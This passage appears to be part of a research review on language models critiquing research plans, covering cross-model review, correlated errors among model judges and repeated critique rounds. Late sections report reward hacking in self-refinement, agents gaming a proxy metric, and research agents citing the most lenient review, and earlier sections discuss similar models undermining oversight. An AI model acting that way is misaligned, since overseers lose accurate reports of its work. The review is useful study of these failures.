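| Codex | Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Codex | Codex | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude | Codex | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

Claude and Codex both significantly improved Codex's programs, but Codex made Claude's significantly worse. Codex fixed as many of Claude's wrong programs as Claude did, so the harm came entirely from breaking programs that worked. In one case, it replaced a correct solution with one that used a different data structure and failed.

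It is harder to judge which model should review the other's drafts. Codex's drafts with Claude's review solved 104 problems, and Claude's drafts with Codex's review solved 96, but the difference is not significant. Xiang and colleagues also point out that the two models started from very different scores. Claude's drafts had few errors for Codex to fix and many correct solutions that a review could break.

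The final score depended mostly on the reviewer. It was about 90% or 91% when Claude reviewed and about 83% or 85% when Codex did, whoever had written the draft. This makes sense because the reviewer submitted the final program and could solve the problem again from scratch. A critic that only writes comments has less power to improve or damage a draft. Some repairs also had little to do with criticism. In one, Claude removed formatting marks that had prevented the testing software from reading the program.

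With all four pairings, we can estimate the effect of difference apart from ability:

effect of difference = average of the two mixed pairings − average of the two self-reviews

Each average includes each model once as writer and once as reviewer, so if one model is generally better at either job, its advantage cancels out. Here the effect is (89.7 + 82.8)/2 − (91.4 + 84.5)/2 = −1.7 points, or four programs out of 232. There is no sign that using a different model helps, although chance could easily hide a small benefit. The result might also differ for a pair of models that both made many mistakes.

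Claude alone was also cheaper, at about $0.23 per problem, while a Codex draft reviewed by Claude cost $0.44 and did no better. A team with access to a clearly stronger model should at least consider having it write the research plan instead of reviewing one.

### Weak critics and similar critics

*CriticBench* (2024), an early benchmark of how well models criticise and correct reasoning, reports that strong models were consistently better critics than weak ones. Weak models' answers were also easier to criticise accurately, perhaps because their errors were more obvious. But some weak models criticised a strong model's answers about as well as the strong model itself did, or better. Being a different model can therefore make up for some lack of ability in a critic, at least among models of that period.

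Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, give stronger evidence for using a different model. They tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems with known answers. The critic only accepted or rejected each answer, and the researchers estimated what would happen if the generator kept trying until the critic accepted one:

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

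Keeping only the answers a critic accepted raised accuracy most when the critic came from a different model family than the generator, less when it came from the same family, and least when the generator checked itself. The gain is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the generator's overall accuracy, so if a generator is right 60% of the time and 75% of the accepted answers are right, the gain is 15 points. Critics also accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own.

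Differences in model ability also complicate this comparison. A generator that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points from a critic. A strong model therefore has little to gain from checking itself, but it can add a lot by checking weaker models from other families. Strong reasoning models may also have already checked their work. Qwen3 used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of its solutions, while the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 did so in only 1–2%.

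The link between similarity and accepting wrong answers is harder to explain away, and it suggests that a critic trained like the generator may be more likely to accept the generator's mistakes. Lu and colleagues found larger gains in mathematics and logic than in questions of fact, where checking an answer requires much the same knowledge as answering. A critic of research plans has to check both reasoning and facts.

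*Prompt Codebooks* (2026), which describes a system that improves the instructions for a language model, compares critics of the same size from different model families. The model using the instructions was Llama-3.1-8B. The average score over six benchmarks was 49.44 when the critic was a trainable copy of that model and 46.58 when it was Qwen3-8B, from another developer. A smaller Llama critic with 3 billion parameters lowered the score by 9.52 points. Changing the family brought no benefit here, and reducing the size did more harm, though two models of equal size can still differ in ability.

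### Different models judging the same plans

In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models the same research plans and instructions. Each of the 1,858 items pairs an experiment from a published machine learning paper with a copy that contains one planted flaw, such as more tuning for one method than for its rival. The typical plan has about 1,050 words, and the flaw changes about 2% of the text. The researchers estimate that 86% of the items are valid, based on checks by people with graduate training in the field.

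Each model saw every pair of plans twice, once in each order, and had to choose the sounder plan both times. Random guessing would succeed on 25% of pairs. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 77.9%, and Claude Opus 4.6 on 43%. Both models come from Anthropic, so accuracy can differ greatly between versions from the same developer.

Opus 4.6 had also planted the flaws, but its low score is weak evidence of a blind spot for its own work. Its choices depended heavily on which plan came first, and it was right in about 66% of single presentations. The researchers had also removed items that some models found easy, which may affect some models' scores more than others. The results for Anthropic's later models are more informative. They were the best at spotting flaws planted by an Anthropic model, so a critic evidently doesn't have to come from another developer to be useful.

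A critic normally sees one plan at a time, which is harder than comparing two. When the models rated each plan separately, Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did almost equally well. Opus 5 gave the sound version the higher score on 68.8% of the items and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 67.6%, where guessing would give 50%. Models often noticed the planted flaw but dismissed it as standard practice, or preferred the flawed plan because it was more detailed. On the harder items, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the sound plan more often when they also received written reviews of both plans.

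The experiment measures choices and scores, not written criticism or the quality of revised plans. It also doesn't compare a model's judgments of its own plans with its judgments of other models' plans.

Critics from different developers may also pay attention to different things. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), a study of reviews of finished papers, Claude Haiku 4.5 praised writing quality 5.1 percentage points more often than human reviewers did, and GPT-5.4-mini praised it 7.0 points less often. But every model criticised writing quality less often than people did, so a second critic can emphasise something new and still neglect the same subject as the first. These figures measure only what the models mention, so they don't show which reviews were right.

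### An experiment that would separate difference from ability

No published experiment seems to have changed only the critic's model and measured whether the revised research plans were better. Panigrahi and colleagues compared positions for the critic rather than different critics of the same plans, though they acknowledge that the quality of the feedback depends on the critic's model.

A suitable experiment would use two models from different developers with similar scores on a test such as *Tampered ML*. Each would write a plan for every research goal, then criticise both plans in a fresh session. The critics would have the same goal, prompt, tools and word limit. A third model would make all the revisions, so that a critic couldn't gain an advantage by rewriting the plan itself, as the code reviewers could. Experts would score the revised plans without knowing which models had written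 or criticised them.

Suppose the average improvements on a ten-point scale were as follows.

| Writer | A criticises | B criticises |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.8 |

B is the better critic on average (0.75 against 0.65), and B's plans improve more than A's. On average, plans improve by 0.2 points more when the critic is a different model from the one that wrote the plan, since (0.7 + 0.9)/2 − (0.4 + 0.8)/2 = 0.2. A team that tested only A's plans would have seen B beat A by 0.3 points and might have attributed the whole gap to using a different model.

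Detecting an effect this small would take about 294 hours of expert scoring. If the random variation in each plan's score has a standard deviation of one point, a study would need about 196 research goals to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 points at the usual 5% significance level. With four revised plans per goal, experts would have to score 784 plans. The total assumes that scoring one plan takes half of the 45 minutes that Goel and colleagues' experts spent on each pair.

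A test of whether a different model is a better critic should use plans containing models' natural mistakes, because planted flaws can't show what the model that wrote the plan doesn't know. Experts should also mark each of the critic's comments as correct or mistaken, since a different model may find more faults but also reject more sound choices. Including a weaker and a stronger model from each developer would show whether a team gains more from changing developers or from using the best model it already has.

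Researchers could first run a simpler version by asking several models to critique the flawed plans in *Tampered ML* and counting how often each one names the planted flaw. The models could also critique the sound versions, as a check for false alarms. This would compare the critics on identical plans, but it wouldn't show whether their comments lead to better plans.

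## Do different models miss the same faults?

Different models often miss the same faults, though probably less often than two runs of one model do. A second critic therefore finds fewer new faults than you would expect from its success rate alone. The evidence comes from code, exam questions and finished papers. No published study seems to have measured how often different models miss the same faults in research plans.

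### What a second critic adds

Suppose critic A finds a share *r*A of the faults in a piece of work and critic B finds a share *r*B. If they are independent, B is just as likely to find a fault that A missed as one that A found, and

share found by at least one = *r*A + *r*B − *r*A*r*B

The last term is there because the sum counts the faults that both critics find twice.

In the first round of Song's experiment, Claude found 56 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. The formula predicts that together they would find 96 (64.1%). They found only 85 (56.7%), because both models found 35 of the errors, while independent critics would have both found about 24. GPT-5.4 found 62.5% of the errors that Claude had found but only 30.9% of those Claude had missed, which is the figure that matters to a team that has already run Claude.

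The correlation between the two critics' results, *φ*, is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they find exactly the same errors. Here it is 0.31. The formula then becomes

share found by at least one = *r*A + *r*B − *r*A*r*B − *φ*√(*r*A(1 − *r*A)*r*B(1 − *r*B))

and the new term accounts for the missing 7.4 percentage points.

Two sessions of the same model find more of the same errors than sessions of two different models do. Song divided the number of errors that both sessions found by the number that at least one found. The average was 52% for two fresh Claude sessions, 59% for two GPT-5.4 sessions, and 46% for one session of each model. The percentage can also be lower because one model finds more errors than the other, so it doesn't measure shared blind spots alone.

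The shortfall doesn't prove that the models share blind spots either, because it also appears when some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose half of the errors are easy and half are hard, and each critic finds 70% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each critic finds 40% overall, so the formula predicts 64% for the pair. But if the critics are independent on every error, together they find 91% of the easy ones and 19% of the hard ones, or 55% overall.

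Song's errors varied in difficulty. Claude found 48% of the false facts but only 13% of the things that would fail in their real setting. GPT-5.4, which also had the original request, found 58% and 26%. If we apply the formula separately to each of the five types of error, using these average rates, the prediction falls by about two points, much less than the gap. However, errors of the same type can also differ in difficulty.

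If different models miss the same faults, the reason matters when deciding who should read the plan next. A human expert may also miss faults that are hard to find, but might immediately see those that fall in a blind spot language models share.

Correlated errors also make it harder to judge how many faults are left. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same calculation for two critics is

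estimated total = A's faults × B's faults / faults found by both

For Claude and GPT-5.4, this gives 56 × 64 / 35, or about 102 errors. Together they had found 85 and missed 65, although the estimate implies they missed only 17. Two critics that largely agree could easily make a research plan look safer than it is.

### When two models give the same wrong answer

Multiple-choice questions allow a more direct test, because two models that are both wrong can still choose different answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models across two public leaderboards. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would agree a third of the time. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, where most questions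 have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

Models from the same developer or with the same architecture agreed more on their errors. More accurate models also did, even when they had different developers and architectures. A team that picks the best model from each of two companies may therefore get less variety than it expects.

However, random choice is a low baseline. Some wrong answers reflect common misconceptions, and people would often choose them too. Mistakes in the answer key may also contribute, because if the key is wrong, accurate models will agree on the right answer and the study will count it as a shared error. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models tested got wrong, and on some of these every model gave the same answer.

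In Kim and colleagues' third test, which was closer to reviewing, twenty models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and the researchers rated some of the same pairs by hand. The models' deviations from the human ratings correlated with one another at about 0.65. Some of this correlation may come from the human ratings, because one unusual human rating makes every model appear to err in the same direction.

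### Judges that share the generator's mistakes

A model that shares the generator's mistakes will tend to approve them. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, the grading model overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked wrong answers as correct when they matched its own. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong.

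Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied this problem with a measure of similarity called CAPA. Two accurate models will agree on most questions just because both are right. CAPA therefore uses the formula for Cohen's kappa, which counts only agreement beyond chance, with its own definitions of observed and chance agreement. Observed agreement is the probability that the two models give the same answer, based on the probabilities that each assigns to the options. For questions with *m* options, if *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right answer,

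chance agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)/(*m* − 1)

Suppose two models give the same answer to 80% of a set of four-option questions. If each is right 80% of the time, chance agreement is 65.3% and CAPA is 0.42. If each is right only half the time, chance agreement is 33.3% and CAPA is 0.70, because much more of their agreement must be on wrong answers.

Nine models judged, without an answer key, whether 39 models had answered science and other knowledge questions correctly. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). After the researchers controlled for accuracy, all nine judges still gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65.

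A critic can miss a fault because it makes the same factual error as the generator, even if it doesn't favour the generator's work. For example, if both models wrongly treat a sleep questionnaire as validated on students, the critic will approve the questionnaire no matter who proposed it. A critic from another developer helps only if it doesn't make the same error.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues also trained strong models on answers supplied by weaker ones, and the strong models improved more when the two were less alike. A critic that differs from the generator may therefore be more useful in training as well. Like Kim and colleagues, they found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Both studies date from the first half of 2025, and the mistakes of today's models could be more or less alike than these results suggest.

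### How many independent votes a panel is worth

More recent work has measured what happens when more models are added. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *φ*,

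effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

The average correlation (*φ*) was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1/*φ*, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never agree on a wrong answer.

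Kohli also tried to account for difficulty by grouping the questions according to how much people disagreed about them. This explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, or 13.5% with finer groups. But disagreement among people measures what people find difficult, so questions that are easy for people and hard for language models would still look like correlated errors. That is the right way to count them for a team deciding whether to add a human reviewer.

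Results for other panels are similar. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten open models are worth 3.51 independent judges. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check product data for online shops, estimates about 2.6 for a panel of 21 judges, many of which were the same model with different settings. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. By Kohli's formula, a second judge adds 0.31 of an independent vote if it comes from the same family as the first and 0.49 if it comes from a different one.

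These totals depend on what the researchers measure. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 models were worth about 2 votes when judged on right and wrong answers. They were worth 2.3 to 3.8 people at reproducing the spread of human opinion, and 4.2 to 6.5 people in how varied their departures from it were. Li and colleagues also found that replacing one or two of the strongest models in a small panel with weaker but less similar ones raised the variety of errors by 25% to 56%, and accuracy by about a point at most.

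### Pooling faults instead of voting

Critics have an advantage over voters because a pipeline can keep a fault that only one critic reports. If Song had kept only the errors that both Claude and GPT-5.4 reported, the total would have been 35 instead of 85.

GitHub's code review service uses both approaches, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026). The cheapest version has four reviewers and publishes a comment only if enough of them report the same problem. It caught an estimated 57% of the issues in GitHub's tests, at a median cost of $0.19 per review. The most expensive version has eight reviewers from three models, plus another reviewer that checks and combines their findings. It caught 67% of the issues, at $7.90 per review.

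The checking matters because pooling also collects every critic's false alarms. In one of GitHub's examples, a reviewer warned that an app would crash if a product was missing. Another file already handled that case, so the service had a reason to drop the warning.

GitHub also compared one model with two at the same budget of $3 per review. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2% of the critical bugs, while the best single-model setup caught 61.3%. Because the budgets were equal and the comparison was with the best single-model setup, neither extra computing nor a stronger second model easily explains the gain. The gain is about five points, though, and GitHub also used the benchmark to develop the product.

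### Eight models reviewing the same papers

The largest test on research papers appears in a preprint that Yuxiang Wei and colleagues submitted on 3 December 2026. They had eight models review 1,404 past submissions to six machine learning conferences, according to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026). The models came from different families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek.

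Together, the eight reviews left out 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had identified. If each model had independently missed 70% of these weaknesses, all eight would have missed only about 6%. Part of this gap could be because some weaknesses were harder to spot than others, and some may have been matters of taste that no model would raise.

The panel did better on ratings, agreeing with independent human ratings about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would. Eight model reviews usually cost far less than three human ones, so the panel may be good value, but a panel can predict a paper's score and still miss the reason the paper deserves it.

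Letting the models read one another's reviews brought their ratings closer together but no closer to the human ratings. Models don't always agree at first. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), the ratings of six AI reviewers had correlations between 0.15 and 0.66. Four of the six rated at least 80% of the papers as weak accepts or better, while Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet did so for 7% to 17%. Discussion can remove such differences without adding information about the paper, so agreement after models exchange reviews is weaker evidence than agreement between critics who worked separately.

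Wei and colleagues also asked nine models to decide whether each paper should be accepted. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of the papers when they read the AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the human reviews. The comparison is biased towards the human reviews because the conferences had used them to make their decisions.

### Human reviewers disagree too

Human reviewers also miss faults that their colleagues notice. King and Worthington cite earlier research showing that reviewers often disagree and miss major errors. In CMU's study of individual review comments, the overlap was 3% between two human reviewers and 21% between two AI reviewers, according to the abstract as reproduced by the research index OpenTrain.

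By that standard, omitting 33% to 47% of other people's criticisms is not obviously a bad result. To interpret it, we would need to know what share of one reviewer's criticisms a panel of other people would omit. But the low overlap between human reviewers suggests that each additional person adds more new comments than each additional model. Three AI reviewers in CMU's study covered only about half of the specific criticisms that people made.

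Human error alone probably doesn't explain the models' omissions. In CMU's study, experts judged 92.3% of the top-rated human reviewers' comments to be correct, and 79.1% of the lowest-rated reviewers' comments. If 21% of the human criticisms in Wei's study were also wrong, and the models left out every one of them, the models would still have missed real weaknesses amounting to 12% to 26% of the list.

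Scoring models by their agreement with people can also make the models look worse than they are. Wei and colleagues' main measure gives no credit for a real weakness that only a model noticed, and no human had raised 26% of the issues in CMU's study. If the test on clinical trial reports had used the human reviews as its standard, the best model would have received no credit for most of the planted errors it found.

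The human reviews that AI critics are compared with are changing too. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) finds that conference reviews of the same paper have become less independent in both content and wording. If more reviewers now use language models, human and AI reviews will agree more even if neither gets better at finding faults. A test of critics on research plans would therefore need experts who work without models. Its list of faults would also need to include any that a model raises first and the experts then confirm.

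## What happens when critique is repeated?

Each round of critique usually improves the work less than the one before, and repeated critique can make the work worse if revision spoils enough sound material. No published experiment seems to have had experts judge every version of a research plan over many rounds. The evidence comes from exam questions, essays, code, texts with strict word counts, and lists of papers' weaknesses, and from two attempts by AI agents to carry out whole research projects.

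### The long-run limit

If the fix rate *f* and the break rate *b* stay the same in every round, repeating the one-round formula brings the share of sound items to the level where repairs and damage balance:

long-run share sound = *f*/(*f* + *b*)

After *t* rounds, the share is

limit + (1 − *f* − *b*)^*t* × (starting share − limit)

The table follows a plan of 100 items, 60 of them sound at the start, under two critics.

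| Round | Sound items, *f* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.1 | Sound items, *f* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 1 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| 2 | 69.6 | 56.4 |
| 3 | 71.8 | 55.1 |
| 5 | 73.8 | 53.3 |
| Limit | 75.0 | 50.0 |

With the better critic, the first round brings 40% of the total gain and the first three bring 78%. The share of the plan that is sound at the start affects how long the plan takes to approach the limit, but not the limit. A critic that raises a weaker plan to 75% sound would therefore lower a plan that starts at 90% to 75%.

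The limit depends only on the ratio of the fix rate to the break rate. Halving the break rate from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the limit from 75% to about 86%, and so does doubling the fix rate from 0.3 to 0.6. If a critic already finds many faults, stopping the generator from acting on false alarms may be easier than finding twice as many faults.

A plan keeps changing after it reaches its limit. In the 75% case, each round repairs 7.5 items and spoils 7.5 others. In a plan with only ten items, the number of sound ones would vary around 7.5 with a standard deviation of about 1.4, so the last version could easily be worse than an earlier one.

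### Do the rates stay constant?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derive the same limit in different notation. Their "confidence level" is the chance that a model keeps a right answer (1 − *b*), and their "critique score" is the chance that it corrects a wrong one (*f*). They estimated both from a single round, predicted accuracy in later rounds, and compared the predictions with five actual rounds. The predictions fitted well across eight models and eight sets of questions, though they did not test every combination.

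They also gave Llama3-8B starting answers of which 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% were correct, and its accuracy ended up at the same level each time. When the prompt included "Are you sure?", the model's accuracy on school mathematics fell towards a limit below its starting level. When an outside check stopped it from changing right answers, making *b* zero, accuracy rose towards 100%.

The limit follows by arithmetic if the two rates are constant, so these experiments mainly test whether they are. The set-up made constant rates more likely, because the model saw only its latest answer and the researchers asked the question again without giving it a written critique. Yang and colleagues also tracked the two rates over several rounds and found them nearly constant, but they published this check only for Llama3-8B.

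Constant rates are unrealistic when some faults are harder to repair than others. Suppose a plan has 40 faulty items, and the generator repairs 60% of the remaining easy half in each round and none of the hard half. Ignoring newly spoiled items, the fix rate is 30% in the first round. Most of the remaining faults are hard, so the rate falls to 17% in the second round and 8% in the third. A forecast that assumed the first round's rate would continue would be too optimistic.

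The break rate can change too. If the rates were constant, the net gain or loss would shrink with each round. *Feedback Over Form* (2026), a study of small models repairing code, found growing losses instead. When the models had to keep revising, one set-up lost a net 6 problems in the first round, 7 in the second and 22 in the third, and another lost 7, 9 and 13. These figures come from single runs, but they suggest that extrapolating from one round can also underestimate the harm.

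### False alarms in later rounds

In *More Rounds, More Noise*, Song (2026) tested whether a second review finds enough new faults to justify its false alarms. The test used the 30 pieces of work and 150 planted errors from the cross-model experiment, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the critic. The critic reviewed the work in a fresh session, then wrote follow-up questions. In some conditions, another session read the work and answered them. A new session then reviewed the work again.

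The table gives averages per piece, with the findings of both rounds pooled.

| Reviews | Planted errors found | False alarms | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 2.64 | 5.23 | 52.9% | 37.6% |
| Second review, with the questions | 2.96 | 9.17 | 59.1% | 29.3% |
| Second review, with questions and answers | 3.03 | 8.47 | 60.7% | 30.3% |
| Second review, with neither | 3.10 | 9.70 | 62.0% | 26.3% |

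With questions and answers, the second round raised the number of false alarms by 62% and recall by about 8 points. Some rise in false alarms is inevitable because pooling two reviews can only add comments, so the accuracy of the new comments is better evidence of the second round's value. About one in three distinct comments in the first round matched a planted error. The second round added 0.37 matches and 3.24 false alarms per piece, so only about one in ten of its new comments matched an error.

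The fall in F1 slightly exaggerates the problem because Song counts duplicate reports of the same error against precision. Precision fell from 29.7% to 20.4%, but without the duplicates it would have fallen from about 34% to 26%. In a pilot on ten pieces that included a third round, F1 dropped from 36.6% after one round to 27.0% after two and 21.6% after three.

Song attributes the extra false alarms to pressure on the critic, which invents errors when it is asked for more after finding the easy ones. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the most false alarms came from the second reviewer that received nothing from the first round and so couldn't have known there had been one. Two reviews of the same text may just make different mistakes. There were also real errors left to find, since both rounds together missed about 40% of those planted.

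The questions and answers caused a different problem. In the pilot, the reviewer was prompted to check the answers as well, and in one case three of its four new comments criticised the answers instead of the work. A critic that reads a generator's replies to an earlier review could likewise argue with the replies and neglect the plan.

In a real pipeline, the generator revises the plan between reviews, which lowers the critic's precision even if the critic doesn't change. Suppose a critic finds 60% of the faults in any plan and always raises three false alarms. If the first draft has ten faults, the critic reports six real faults and three false ones, so 67% of its comments are right. If a later draft has only two faults, the critic reports an average of 1.2 real faults and still three false ones, so 29% are right. A generator that keeps accepting every comment will then do more and more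 harm.

In the later paper *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song declines to rely on the conclusions of the earlier preprints, including this one, because they have a single author and no peer review. It also summarises this preprint's result as more false alarms "without improving recall", which contradicts the preprint's own figures. The audit that led Song to discard some records covered an older set of reviews, not the ones in this preprint, so nobody has confirmed or refuted these. In the older set, a second review in the original conversation found fewer planted errors than the first (22.7% against 28.3%).

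Song recommends running several separate reviews at once instead of one after another. Keeping only findings that appeared in at least two of three reviews gave an F1 of 39.3%, slightly better than a single review. For a research plan, this filter would remove many false alarms but also discard any fatal flaw found in only one review.

### Revisions that narrow the work

A revision can improve the points it deals with and lose others. In *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations*, Al Azher, Guo and Alhoori (2026) removed the limitations sections from machine learning papers and had language models list the papers' weaknesses. One agent looked for weaknesses acknowledged elsewhere in the paper, another inferred flaws in the method, and a third wrote as a peer reviewer. Some versions added a fourth agent that drew on related papers. A model scored each agent's list and sent it back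 with comments if the score was below 8 out of 10.

The researchers compared the combined lists with the limitations that each paper's authors or conference reviewers had stated, about 19 per paper. With Llama 3 8B and three agents, one round of feedback raised the share of generated limitations that matched a stated one from 36.59% to 44.77%. But the share of stated limitations that the list covered fell from 66.45% to 53.83%, so the revised lists missed about two more per paper.

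Al Azher and colleagues explain that feedback led the model to refine its earlier points instead of looking for new ones. Another, simpler reason may be that adding the comments left less room for the paper itself, because Llama 3 8B could read only about 8,000 tokens and the researchers cut off anything longer. The gain in precision is also uncertain, because a limitation that matches nothing on the list may still be real.

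The stronger GPT-4o mini did better at first. The judging model rated each of the four agents on depth, originality, usefulness for action and range of topics. After one round of feedback, 15 of these 16 scores rose. After a second round, all 12 scores for three of the agents fell, though many fell only slightly. Only the agent that copied out stated limitations kept improving. It had started with the lowest scores and had the most clearly defined task.

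A research plan can narrow in the same way, especially under a word limit. If the critic comments only on the sleep questionnaire, the generator may expand that section and cut the rule for handling students who drop out, which the critic had not mentioned because it was sound. A critic that reads only the new draft may miss the omission. Comparing each draft with the previous one would make such losses easier to see.

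### Rising scores within one conversation

A critic's scores can also rise while the work stays the same or gets worse. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 as both author and judge of college application essays. They started with 23 essays written by people. In each of five rounds, the judge commented on an essay and scored it out of ten, and the author then rewrote it. Three human annotators graded each version, and no annotator saw two versions from the same series.

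GPT-3.5 scored the rewritten essays much higher than people did, and the human scores fell in the last round. Another copy of the model graded each essay without seeing the conversation, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. GPT-3.5 could therefore grade the essays about as people did, but being part of the conversation inflated its scores.

The judge's scores clearly diverged from the human ones when author and judge were shown the same number of earlier rounds, and more so with three rounds than with one. When they were shown different numbers of rounds, the divergence was not statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suspect that a model playing both roles with the same history comes to misread the grading criteria in the same way each time. A judge might also give credit for a change because it had asked for it.

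The result resembles over-optimisation in training, although no weights change here. The problem was worst where quality was hardest to define. Human scores for grammar and punctuation rose along with the model's, but those for depth, detail and style either stopped rising after one round or later fell.

GPT-4 had the problem to a lesser degree, and human ratings of its later versions rose. Both models are now several generations old, and no later study seems to have repeated the experiment with current ones. The closest recent evidence is a study of code by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, reproduced in an appendix to *SpecBench* (2026). Agents repeatedly revised programs to improve a proxy for performance on the real task. The proxy improved but real performance did not in 73.8% of attempts on one benchmark and 46.8% on another. The agents were responding to test results rather than a critic's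 opinion, so the study covers only a related problem.

One sensible precaution is to have a fresh session score each version of a research plan without seeing the earlier ones. That session can't check whether the generator addressed previous comments, so a second session could do this. If the critic had asked for more detail on recruitment, the second session would check whether the detail was added, and the first would judge whether the plan is good.

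### Faults found but not repaired

Finding a fault helps only if the generator can repair it. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, tested whether models can repair faults when the feedback contains no errors. They gave 19 models writing tasks that a program could check, such as writing a text of an exact length that includes certain words. After each draft, the program listed every remaining violation, and the model could revise up to eight times.

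Average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Size predicted success poorly among the other models, since Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 75.8% of cases and Qwen3 32B in 56.0%. When Llama and three other small models revised the same drafts, Llama's success rate was 42.5 to 77.1 percentage points higher than the others', so better first drafts can't explain its lead.

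Depending on the type of task, between 79% and 90% of the failed runs included an exact copy of an earlier draft. Among length tasks still unsolved after four revisions, runs made up entirely of repeats had about 95% lower odds of later success than runs with none, after adjusting for how far each draft was from its target. This is another reason to doubt that the fix rate is constant, because a generator that has failed several times is less likely to succeed on the next try.

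The researchers then tried deleting the earlier conversation while keeping the current draft and its feedback. For Llama, this raised the chance of escaping the repetition on the next attempt by 42.2 percentage points, but raised final success by only 10.8 points, to 21.7%. For another model, GLM-4 9B, the gains were 49.2 and 5.0 points. On other tasks, deleting the history sometimes made models more likely to repeat themselves. Starting a new conversation may therefore stop a generator from repeating itself without enabling it to complete the task.

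The best current models nearly always succeeded on these tasks, so failure to follow exact instructions is mostly a problem for weaker models. Criticism of a research plan is rarely so exact. A program could check whether a revised plan follows the instruction "Recruit 356 students." To follow "Rule out natural improvement," the generator has to find a suitable design itself, and no program can confirm that it has.

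Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished machine learning papers. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing resources for experiments and access to the web. It could send drafts to a reviewer that saw only the finished paper, and to three outside reviewing tools. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

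Both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' own reviews had already raised many of the experts' objections. One paper studied the personas that language models adopt, and both the expert and the agent's reviewer complained that the traits it tested looked hand-picked. The other tested a few ways of detecting when data have changed, found that none worked well, and concluded that the whole approach offered no advantage. Both the expert and the reviewer objected that so few failures couldn't support that conclusion.

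In fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They sometimes ran new experiments, one of which overturned the main claim of the personas paper, but neither fundamentally changed its approach after the first ten hours. Each had spent less than half its budget for model use, so they weren't short of money.

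The reviews presented serious and minor problems together, and the agents gave them similar weight. The agents also handled disagreement among reviewers badly. In their final reports, both cited the most lenient outside tool's recommendation to accept early drafts, even though the other reviewers were much more critical. If a generator can choose which review to follow, it may well choose the one that requires the least work.

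This evidence comes from only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and found similar failures. They point out that both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. In their essay about the study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, they acknowledge being known for a particular position in the debate over AI systems improving themselves. They add that their collaborators disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or could not abandon an early idea.

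A plan should be easier to repair than a finished study. Adding a control group to the sleep plan takes a few sentences, while adding one after the trial means running another trial. But a generator can respond to criticism of a plan by adding a caveat, such as "improvement may partly reflect natural recovery". The caveat is honest, but the trial still wouldn't show whether the exercise works. A critic could prevent this by marking the faults that only a change of design can fix.

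### When to stop

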